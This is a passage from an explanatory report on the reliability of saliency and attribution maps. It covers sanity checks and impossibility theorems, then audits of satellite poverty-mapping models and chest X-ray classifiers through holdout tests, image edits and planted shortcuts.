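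Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced practically the same maps however much of the network was random, so they failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights, which suggests that guided backpropagation fails because of the extra rule it adds to that calculation.

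Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The method multiplies the gradient by the image (minus the baseline), so even a random gradient leaves a faint copy of the picture in the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the plain product of gradient and image also showed the bird, whichever layer was random.

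In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained networks to reproduce more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which the networks could do only by memorising them. On new pictures the networks did no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. A viewer could also easily have accepted the integrated gradients maps as genuine.

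The Tanzanian wealth model's saliency maps, which highlighted built structures, came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed. A network with random weights might therefore highlight the same structures.

A method can also pass in one setting and do poorly in another. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. It fell to 0.18 and 0.26 when the whole network was randomised. SmoothGrad's maps therefore hardly reflected what the last layers had learned, although SmoothGrad was among the more sensitive methods in 2018.

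### Disputes over the random-weight test

Three objections have weakened the test's standing. One, raised by Yona and Greenfeld (2021) in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, is that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may do so too. They designed tasks in which the right answer lies in only part of the picture. In one task, each image contained an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, and an irrelevant object, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

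The other two come from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which shows that a map of pure noise does extremely well on the test, because two noise maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours methods that produce speckled maps, such as plain gradients. It also changes less of the network than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks, including the Tanzanian model's MobileNet-V2, also have connections that carry the signal around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a network with such connections, the scores for its 1,000 classes often remained strongly correlated with the originals.

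Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by hiding the areas that each map rated highest, and got a quite different ranking. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients. It may identify areas that matter to the output and still give nearly the same map for an untrained network as for a trained one.

Randomising every layer answers the objection about the lower layers, because none of them keeps its learned weights. But similar maps still would not prove that the method ignores the weights. An untrained convolutional network also responds to edges, so a faithful map of it might show edges. This hardly matters for a poverty researcher, because if the trained and untrained networks give the same map, the map contains no evidence about what the model learned from the wealth data.

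Researchers now use the test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all layers and leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that passing it is necessary but not sufficient.

### Why the same score can come from opposite models

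Even a method that depends on every weight may not answer the question people use it to answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the estimate and the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

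The question is how the estimate would change if one input changed somewhat, for instance if a village were a little hazier. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

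Under these assumptions, a model exists for every combination of score and local behaviour. The following four models have haze as their only input. The village's haze is 0.6, the baseline is 0, and each model's estimate changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Haze 0 | Haze 0.5 | Haze 0.6 | Haze 0.7 | Score of haze | Effect of 0.1 more haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 12 | 0 |
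| B | 50 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 12 | +2 |
| C | 50 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 12 | −2 |
| D | 50 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 0 | +2 |

When a model has only one input, completeness fixes that input's score at the estimate for 0.6 minus the estimate for 0. Haze therefore scores 12 points in models A, B and C, although a little more haze would leave one estimate unchanged, raise another and lower the third. Haze scores 0 points in model D, yet near 0.6 that model's estimate depends on haze just as much as model B's does. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because the estimate can be a sum in which haze has its own separate function.

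The theorem states the result in terms of error rates. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to small changes in haze. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of flagging any model that is sensitive, and specificity is its lowest chance of clearing any model that isn't. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule has at least a 90% chance of flagging each sensitive model, its guaranteed chance of clearing an insensitive one is at most 10%, which is no better than flagging 90% of models at random.

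The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP may still work on some trained networks, and in a plain weighted sum the scores do show how the model behaves. The scores in the table also correctly give the effect of removing all the haze, which would lower the estimates of A, B and C by exactly 12 points. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

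Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether real networks come close to the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond when they changed one input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. A single pixel rarely matters much, so the results are weaker evidence about whole roofs or roads.

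Their remedy is to change the input and rerun the model, many times if necessary. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful dependence with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

### Three controls for a poverty map

A researcher who still wants to interpret the maps can first measure how much of their content doesn't depend on the trained model. This takes three controls, each using the same images and the same summary statistic as the real maps, such as the average score on roofs divided by the average over the whole image.

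An edge filter can test how much of the roofs' prominence comes from contrast alone. The test runs a Laplace filter over each band of the image and takes absolute values. If the real maps give roofs 2.0 times the average score and the filter gives them 1.9, contrast could explain nearly all of their prominence. If the filter gives 1.2, contrast explains much less. The brightness of the raw image is a second comparison that needs no extra computation. If there is a close match, the map is no evidence for or against the model using roofs, and the model may well use their edges.

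**Randomising the network** means replacing all its weights, including those of the final regression, and computing the maps again for several random draws. Comparing the maps by rank, both with and without the signs, avoids the problem that integrated gradients had with absolute values. If the network started from ImageNet, it also helps to compute maps with its original ImageNet filters. These filters already respond to edges and textures, so only the difference between their maps and the trained network's maps can reflect what the network learned about night lights or wealth.

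**A network trained on shuffled labels** can serve as a control. Each cluster gets the wealth value of another cluster chosen at random, and the model is then trained as before. If the new maps highlight roofs as strongly as the old ones, the highlighting doesn't come from a link between roofs and wealth. In a ridge regression, the penalty has to be low enough for the model to fit the shuffled values. Because shuffled wealth is unpredictable, the usual way of choosing the penalty would shrink the weights almost to zero and leave the maps nearly blank. In a model trained in two stages, shuffling only the survey values leaves the night-light network unchanged, so a full control has to shuffle the night-light values too.

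Shuffling can also test whether the maps would reveal a model that merely recognises the region. If researchers shuffle wealth values only among clusters in the same region, each region keeps its average, but the link between a cluster's appearance and its own wealth within the region disappears. A network trained on these values can learn how regions differ, but not which clusters within a region are poor. If its maps look like those of the real model, the maps can't show whether the real model has learned to identify poorer clusters within a region or only to recognise the region.

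## Checking a poverty model by changing the data

Even an attribution map that passes these controls shows only that its content depends on the trained model. To find out whether the model relies on roofs or on the look of a region, researchers can change the data and measure the effect on the estimates or their accuracy. Some of these intervention tests take much more work than others, so an auditor would start with the ones that only divide existing survey data differently, and would retrain models last.

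| Test, in order | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole countries | Surveys from several countries | Recognition of a country, and links that stop at its border | Links that hold in every surveyed country but fail elsewhere |
| Score urban and rural places separately | An urban or rural label for each cluster | Reliance on the urban-rural divide | Recognition of a region within either group |
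| Predict change in the same places | Two surveys or censuses of those places | Reliance on features that never change | Accidental links between growth and region |
| Edit the images and keep the model fixed | The model and its images | Reliance on a named feature | Features that nobody thought of editing |
| Plant a shortcut and retrain | The training data and some computing | Whether the maps would reveal a shortcut of that kind | What the original model relies on |

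### Holding out places

Researchers usually train a model on a random 80% of the survey clusters and test it on the rest. This test is too easy for models that use satellite images, because images of neighbouring clusters overlap in the many studies that use images 6.72 km wide, and a model can recognise a test village from a training image. To prevent this, Pettersson, Kakooei and colleagues (2023), in *Time Series of Satellite Imagery Improve Deep Learning Estimates of Neighborhood-Level Poverty*, kept clusters with overlapping images on the same side of the split.

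In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) measured how much random splits overstate a model's performance in Sri Lanka. Their model used phone records and satellite data to identify the poorest quarter of the country's smallest administrative units, as ranked by a census. It found 87.0% of them with a random split, but 82.9% when the researchers held out whole groups of about 40 units.

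Holding out whole countries is an even harder test, because the model gains nothing by recognising a country's soil and predicting that country's average wealth. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues reported an average r² of 0.70 in countries where their model had not trained, and no country fell below 0.5. Newer results are similar. A network by Pettersson, Kakooei and colleagues, which uses a series of images spanning 30 years, reached 0.76 in new areas and 0.72 in new countries. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a network retrained on the 2020 data, with an r² of 0.75 in unseen villages of the training countries and 0.69 across ten held-out countries (correlations of 0.868 and 0.830). Accuracy drops only slightly in new countries, so recognising individual countries can't be its main source.

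These figures are all squared correlations, which don't measure errors in the overall level. Such errors would matter to a programme with a fixed poverty line. Zheng and colleagues found that their model, Tempov, had an r² above 0.65 in countries from which it had no survey data, but they acknowledge that it is still difficult to get the absolute level right across borders. Pettersson and colleagues, whose 2026 model gives a range for each neighbourhood, recommend a small, recent survey in every region where a programme will use the estimates.

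Passing this test is weak evidence about which features a model uses. Yeh and colleagues' network did almost as well in held-out countries with night lights alone as with night lights and daytime images together. A much simpler method, which found places with similar night lights and averaged their wealth, also did almost as well. If coastal villages are richer than average in both the training countries and the held-out one, a model that uses the sea to predict wealth will pass too.

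The result also applies only to the kinds of places that the held-out surveys cover. In *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*, Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on household surveys from 36 African countries and ran it unchanged on areas where refugees, other displaced people and their hosts live. They then trained part of it further on surveys of those groups and tested it in regions it had not trained on.

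| Country | R², unchanged | Correlation, unchanged | R², after further training | Correlation, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The low correlations in the third column show that the unchanged model ranked places poorly by wealth, as well as misjudging how wealthy they were. We would expect this if the link between visible buildings and wealth doesn't hold around refugee camps, where aid affects both. But this isn't clear evidence of a shortcut, because the new surveys defined wealth somewhat differently, adding food security and land, and the retrained model also received building outlines that the original never had.

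An average over held-out places can hide a bad failure in one of them. When Algama and colleagues held out one Sri Lankan province at a time, the model found 94.4% of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46.1% in Northern Province. Picking at random would find 25%. They mention conflict history, livelihoods and phone coverage as possible reasons but didn't test any of them.

Northern Province might also just be harder to predict, whatever the training data. A comparison in *WILDS* helps to separate the two explanations. *WILDS* trained a network on satellite images from before 2013 to recognise 62 types of building and land use. In Africa, its accuracy was 69.1% on other images from those years and 32.3% on images from 2016 onwards. *WILDS* then trained a second network on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. Its accuracy on the later test images was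 48.6% in the region where it did worst, so a good part of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test images. For a poverty model, the equivalent is to move some of the failing province's clusters into the training set, remove an equal number of others, and test on the rest of the province.

### Removing the gap between town and country

A model that only distinguishes towns from villages can score well on a national test, and it may also work well in other countries because towns are richer than villages in most countries. Aiken and colleagues measured how well this distinction alone could predict wealth. In each of ten countries, they trained one model to predict wealth from satellite images and another to predict only whether a place was urban, then used both to rank places by wealth.

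| Country | Rank correlation with wealth, wealth model | Rank correlation with wealth, urban model |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In Honduras, a model that has learned nothing about wealth ranks places nearly as well as one trained on wealth. This doesn't prove that the wealth model uses the same information, but it shows that we could hardly tell from a national score whether it does.

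Scoring urban and rural places separately removes that advantage. Across the ten countries, the wealth models' rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure. A simulated aid programme for the poorest 20% of places found 54 to 71% of them when it covered a whole country, but 46 to 65% when it covered only urban places and 38 to 73% for only rural ones.

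Part of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose wealth has a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from the gap between town and country and 60 from differences within each. If a model's squared error averages 30 everywhere, its R² is

$$1 - \frac{30}{100} = 0.70 \text{ nationally}, \qquad 1 - \frac{30}{60} = 0.50 \text{ within each group}$$

The estimates are equally accurate in both calculations, but there is less variation to explain within each group. A model that used only whether a place was urban would score 0.40 nationally and 0 within each group. So the score within each group is more informative than the size of the drop, and an auditor should report that score along with the average error in points.

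In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.756 among rural units and 0.516 among urban ones. All 1,925 units they had labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban neighbourhoods to learn from. Its urban ranking therefore shows how well what it learned in rural areas applies to urban ones. *WILDS* makes this kind of weakness easier to see by scoring poverty models in held-out countries on the lower of their urban and rural correlations.

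Aiken and colleagues tried to correct the averages by adding one constant to all urban estimates and another to all rural ones. This often brought the split of aid between urban and rural areas closer to what the surveys implied, but it can't fix the ranking within either group, because every estimate in the group shifts by the same amount.

A model can still do well among villages by detecting that they belong to a rich district. Such a model should fail where a village's wealth differs from that of its surroundings. Algama and colleagues tested this by comparing each unit's wealth with the average of its eight nearest neighbours. The third of units that differed most had errors 10.8% larger than the third that differed least. This is weak evidence that the model relies on the surroundings, because phone masts also blur neighbouring places together, and unusual places are harder for most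 models. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the model overestimates or underestimates wealth. A model that predicts a district's average will overestimate the district's poor villages and underestimate its rich ones. These errors will be larger than the ones it makes for equally poor or rich villages in districts whose wealth is similar to theirs.

### Asking for change instead of level

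Soil, coastlines and distance to a city hardly change in ten years, so a model that relies on them can't detect which villages have become richer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with censuses of the same places about ten years apart. Tempov's average R² for wealth levels was 0.87 and 0.85 in the two Malawian censuses and 0.74 and 0.73 in the two Mozambican ones. For the change between censuses, it was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. The models they compared it with did much worse on change, and their predictions were often nearly random. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models may have overfitted to fixed geography.

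A model that gives each village the same estimate in both years can estimate poverty levels very accurately, but it can't detect any change between the years.

| Village | Wealth in 2008 | Wealth in 2018 | Estimate in both years | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 | +4 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 19 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 34 | 32 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 38 | 39 | −2 | 0 |

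The model's R² is 0.98 in each year but −0.11 for the change between years. Steady accuracy over time doesn't show that a real model can predict change either. Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, predicted income in six American metropolitan areas, and their best model's R² stayed between 0.41 and 0.42 in every year from 2020 to 2023. This tests predictions of income levels in each of the four years, and a model whose estimates never changed could pass.

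Failing the change test doesn't prove that a model relies on fixed geography, because noise in the surveys could also be the cause. Yeh and colleagues could explain only 15 to 17% of the change in asset wealth, but the average change was 0.08 standard deviations, small enough for errors in the two surveys to obscure it. When they built an index directly from changes in what households owned, they could explain 35%. Noise can't be the main explanation in Malawi, where Tempov reached 0.69 on the same labels that the other models failed on.

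The other alternative is that the model's estimates vary with the season or the haze, so that the difference between two of them is mostly noise. Tempov was trained on pairs of images from different seasons to prevent this, and Zheng and colleagues found its features steadier over time than those of other foundation models. That finding fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. The spread of the estimated changes would help to distinguish this explanation from fixed geography. A model that relies on soil and coastlines should predict almost no change anywhere, while one that reacts to haze should predict large changes in the wrong places.

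A model could still pass the test with a shortcut, by recognising a village's region and predicting that region's average growth. In Tempov's maps of Africa, differences between countries account for about a third of the variation in wealth change. An auditor should therefore compare the model with a simple rule that predicts each village's change in wealth from its region and starting wealth.

Without a second survey, a model's estimates for later years are untested forecasts. Ndung'u and colleagues ran their South Sudan model on images from 2023, 2024 and 2025 without retraining it, and the average estimate fell by 27% from 2023 to 2025. The fall is consistent with the effects of the war in neighbouring Sudan, but a dry year might also have lowered the estimates. The researchers label the figures as unvalidated and suggest using them to decide where to send survey teams.

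Zheng and colleagues also offer pictures as evidence of what Tempov has learned. They reduced the network's feature vectors to the three combinations that vary most and displayed them as colours. Roads, towns and farmland stand out clearly, and the researchers call this an interpretable basis for the wealth estimates.

The pictures don't support that claim very well. The wealth estimate comes from a linear layer that receives only one feature vector summarising the whole image, so a detailed picture of roads and fields doesn't show what enters the estimate. The three combinations are also the ones that vary most, whether or not they are related to wealth, and a network can distinguish a road from a field without using the difference to estimate wealth. The ten-year test is much better evidence that Tempov uses something besides fixed geography, because a model that used only fixed geography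 would have failed it.

### Editing the image and keeping the model

Tests on survey data can show that a model fails among urban neighbourhoods, but not whether roofs, haze or the coastline caused the errors. To test one feature, an auditor can edit it in the image, run the model again and record the change in the estimate. The model must stay the same, unlike in the Tanzanian study, where the researchers refitted the regression after each edit. The auditor should also record the change in accuracy, because an edit that lowers every estimate by 5 points does not change their ranking.

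Each pixel in a Landsat image is 30 m wide and covers 900 square metres, more than most houses, so an auditor can only mask whole built-up areas. Masking single roofs requires images with pixels well under a metre wide.

Any mask also disturbs the image in ways unrelated to roofs. Suppose a model's estimate for a village is 42 points, and masking the roofs lowers it to 30. The auditor then shifts the same mask so that it covers only bare ground, and the estimate is 35. Of the 12-point drop, 7 points came from the mask itself, so the roofs account for about 5. This assumes that the mask itself has the same effect in both positions, which is more believable if the auditor tries several positions and averages the estimates.

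Colour is easier to edit. Yeh and colleagues randomly varied the brightness of their daytime training images by up to half a standard deviation and the contrast by up to 25%. If changes of that size moved their model's estimates a lot, training would have failed to make the model insensitive to them. But a blue tint changes some bands more than others, and the model may never have been trained on changes like that.

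Swapping backgrounds tests whether a model recognises the region. The auditor cuts out a settlement and pastes it into the surroundings of another. With one rich and one poor settlement, and one rich and one poor region, the estimates might look like this:

| | Surroundings from a rich region | Surroundings from a poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Rich settlement | 60 | 45 |
| Poor settlement | 50 | 35 |

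In this example, the surroundings account for 15 points and the settlement for only 10, so the model would be a poor choice for ranking villages within a region. Pasting leaves seams that could affect the estimate, so the auditor also needs to swap settlements between images from the same region. Those swaps leave seams too, but the region stays the same. Even a clear result needs interpreting, because good farmland around a village may be a sound reason for a higher estimate.

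The main risk with all of these edits is that the new images are unlike anything in the training data. Training only pushes a network towards sensible estimates for images like those it was trained on, so it doesn't determine how the network should respond to a village full of grey rectangles. The estimate might fall sharply because of the rectangles themselves rather than the missing roofs, which would make the roofs look more important than they are. The network might also respond to the rectangles' sharp edges as if they were buildings and keep its estimate high, which would make a model that depends on buildings look safe.

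Auditors can reduce this risk by filling the gap with real ground from the same image instead of a flat colour. They can also compare the network's features for the edited image with its features for real images, and discard the edit if its features are far from all of the real ones. This comparison catches only differences that show up in the features.

To check whether a model responds to haze or season, it may be best to compare real images instead of editing one. Landsat satellites pass over a place about every 16 days, and Pettersson and colleagues collected up to 25 images with little cloud for each location. An auditor can give the model two images of one village, taken a few weeks apart. The villagers' wealth will hardly have changed, so if the estimate moves by 8 points, the model is reacting to something it should ignore. For a model trained on composites, such as Yeh and colleagues'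 three-year medians, the auditor would have to build two composites from different dates. This test suits the features that attribution maps are worst at showing, but it can't check whether the model relies on roofs or coastlines, which look the same in both images.

### Planting a stripe in the survey data

The tests so far examine the model. To test whether readers of attribution maps would notice a shortcut, an auditor can plant one in the poverty data, as other researchers have done with X-rays and photographs. The example below uses invented numbers.

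Suppose wealth averages 30 on a 100-point index, with a standard deviation of 20. The richer half of the clusters averages 45 and the poorer half 15. The auditor adds a faint stripe to the images of 80% of the richer clusters and 20% of the poorer ones, then retrains the model. Clusters with a stripe average 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 39, and clusters without one average 21. A model that used only the stripe would therefore predict 18 more points of wealth for clusters that have it.

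A real model should add less, because the rest of the image already gives away much of what the stripe reveals. Suppose the rest of the image gives an estimate with an R² of 0.7, and the model combines this estimate with the stripe in a linear regression. If the stripe and the image are related only through wealth, and in a linear way, the stripe is worth

$$\beta = \frac{c\,(1 - R^2)}{v - R^2 c^2 / s^2} = \frac{4.5 \times 0.3}{0.25 - 0.7 \times 4.5^2 / 400} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

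Here v = 0.25 is the variance of a stripe that appears in half the images, c = 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 is the stripe's covariance with wealth, and s² = 400 is the variance of wealth.

To check whether the retrained model f has learned the shortcut, the auditor takes n unmarked test images, adds the stripe to each, and averages the shift:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(x_i + \text{stripe}) - f(x_i) \right]$$

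We would expect about 6 points for a model with a planted shortcut and close to 0 for one trained on clean images. We need the clean model for comparison because a stripe might slightly change any network's predictions.

Accuracy would be a much weaker signal. Under the same assumptions, the planted model's R² is 0.72 when the stripe correlates with wealth. If the auditor assigns the stripes at random, it drops to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a clean model. A difference that small would be indistinguishable from the variation between countries.

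Next, the auditor trains ten planted and ten clean models, each from different random starting weights. Yeh and colleagues' final model took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so training twenty would take only about 80 hours. The auditor measures S for each model to check that the planted models rely on the stripe and the clean ones don't. Readers then see all twenty models' attribution maps of the same striped images, without knowing which models are planted, and flag the models they would not trust.

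Suppose the readers flag 6 of the 10 planted models and 5 of the 10 clean ones. A flagged model then has a 6 in 11, or 55%, chance of being planted, compared with 50% for a model picked at random. Flagging eleven models at random would catch at least six planted ones half the time. The maps barely help the readers tell the two kinds apart, while S separates all twenty models. If the readers had flagged 8 planted and 3 clean models, luck would be a poor explanation, because random flagging does that well only 3.5% of the time. Ten models of each kind are too few to rule out a modest ability, so an auditor who gets a result of 6 and 5 might train more models before giving up on the maps.

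If the auditor tells the readers about the stripe, they are looking for a known shortcut, which is easier than most audits. A stripe also has edges and a fixed position, so even a good result wouldn't show that readers could spot haze. To test that, the auditor could repeat the experiment with a slight whitening of the whole image. For a more realistic shortcut, the auditor could leave most of the poor coastal clusters out of the training data, so that sea correlates with wealth in the remaining data, and then check the model's estimates for the omitted clusters. Whatever the readers score, the original model wasn't trained on images with the stripe and may rely on something else.

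### Using the maps to choose the edits

Attribution maps can suggest which features to edit, which helps because an image can be edited in practically unlimited ways and each edit takes work to do well. When a model fails in one province, an auditor can compute maps for the villages with the largest errors and compare them with maps for similar villages that the model got right. If the failures have a bright patch of water or an industrial roof in common, the auditor can start by editing that feature.

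The saliency map only suggests a hypothesis, which the auditor then tests by editing the image. To test whether the model relies on water, the auditor replaces the water with farmland, as suggested for the Tanzanian model, and makes a matched edit elsewhere in the image for comparison. If the estimate hardly changes, the highlighting may have been a false alarm, or other features may carry the same information, so the auditor should remove those features together with the water before ruling it out as a shortcut. Hypotheses about haze, sensors and season have to come from the list the auditor wrote beforehand.

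## What this implies for medical and general-purpose models

Attribution maps should be easier to judge in medicine than in satellite poverty mapping. Radiologists largely agree on where in the body a disease shows, so a bright spot outside the lungs is hard to justify in a pneumonia model. Nobody can say for certain which parts of a village indicate its wealth. The maps are hardest to judge for general-purpose language models, which do so many tasks that nobody could list the features that ought to matter.

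Medical researchers often use saliency maps. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) covers about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied an explanation method. Rahman and colleagues note that medical imaging relies mostly on methods that explain a model after it has been trained, and that brain-imaging researchers often choose one without considering its known weaknesses.

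### COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The University of Washington's Allen School announced the journal version in June 2021.

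In the usual training data, the 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any feature that distinguished the two groups by source therefore also predicted the disease, much as a change of satellite sensor can predict wealth.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and the networks' predictive performance fell by half. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. This left shortcuts as the best explanation, but the researchers couldn't tell from the test which ones, so they turned to saliency maps.

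The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. The researchers used expected gradients, with X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as baselines. These baselines were a good choice because they came from the other source and so differed from the positive images in the features suspected of being shortcuts.

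Later tests with planted shortcuts showed that a text tag can stand out in a network's saliency maps even when the network ignores it, so the maps alone would have been weak evidence. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds more than the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. These figures come from one pair of X-rays, so the typical effect could be smaller, but they leave little doubt that the network used the letters.

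Testing a model at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too, and networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either collection. Some of the accuracy that remained on the Spanish data may therefore come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external tests alone may not be enough, which is a good reason to also try to explain the model.

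This case suited the maps because the letters are small, sharp and always in view. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a less visible problem in COVIDx, another collection of COVID-19 X-rays, where the positive images differed from the negative ones in sharpness and contrast. Like haze, these are properties of the whole image. The researchers detected them by building classifiers that each respond to one suspected property and checking whether each could tell positive images from negative ones.

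DeGrave told the Allen School that the COVID-19 models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, so their shortcuts may not have harmed anyone.

### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

DeGrave and colleagues judged by eye whether a highlighted area made medical sense. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how closely highlighted areas matched medical judgment. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 10 October 2022, and Harvard Medical School covered it in *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

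Two radiologists outlined ten conditions in a set of chest X-rays, and other radiologists outlined them again to provide a human comparison. The researchers then scored seven attribution methods in two ways. A map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the outline. The stricter measure, intersection over union, compares the highlighted area A with the outlined area B:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

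Measuring overlap and counting hits can give very different results. One saliency map for fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078 and still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but on average its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower. The gap was widest for conditions that are small, have complicated shapes or appear in several places at once. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9% lower. But for two of the ten conditions, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the radiologists did.

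A poor match may come from the model or from the map, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. These causes are hard to tell apart in their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected these devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point landed on them only 36% of the time. The error may be in the map, since a coarse Grad-CAM cell can easily put its peak beside a thin tube. The network could also be using something that often accompanies tubes, such as the position of a patient too ill to stand.

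A close match isn't conclusive either. Brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them, and *Feature salience* suggests that this contrast may explain why many medical maps look convincing. The edge-filter control can test whether it does.

### Maps as a warning of wrong diagnoses

Hospitals that display a heatmap beside each diagnosis hope that doctors will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps can warn doctors of errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that compares patches from all over an image) on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models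 flagged were false positives, so a warning would have been useful.

To score each map, the researchers divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and gets 90% of the attribution, the score is 1.5. They then calculated how often a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the cut-off. These are the results for the convolutional network:

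| Test hospital | Attribution inside the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were uninformative at both American hospitals, and in Hanoi they were less informative than model confidence. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks passed the random-weight test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. But a false positive usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its map looks as sensible as the map of a correct finding.

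Combining the two scores didn't help. At the training hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong once the researchers took confidence into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. A rule fitted at the training hospital therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences in which diseases the model flagged at each hospital.

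For a hospital, the network's confidence is a more useful filter than how concentrated its saliency maps are. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the network's flags lowered the share of flags that were false positives from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%, and at the training hospital this raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

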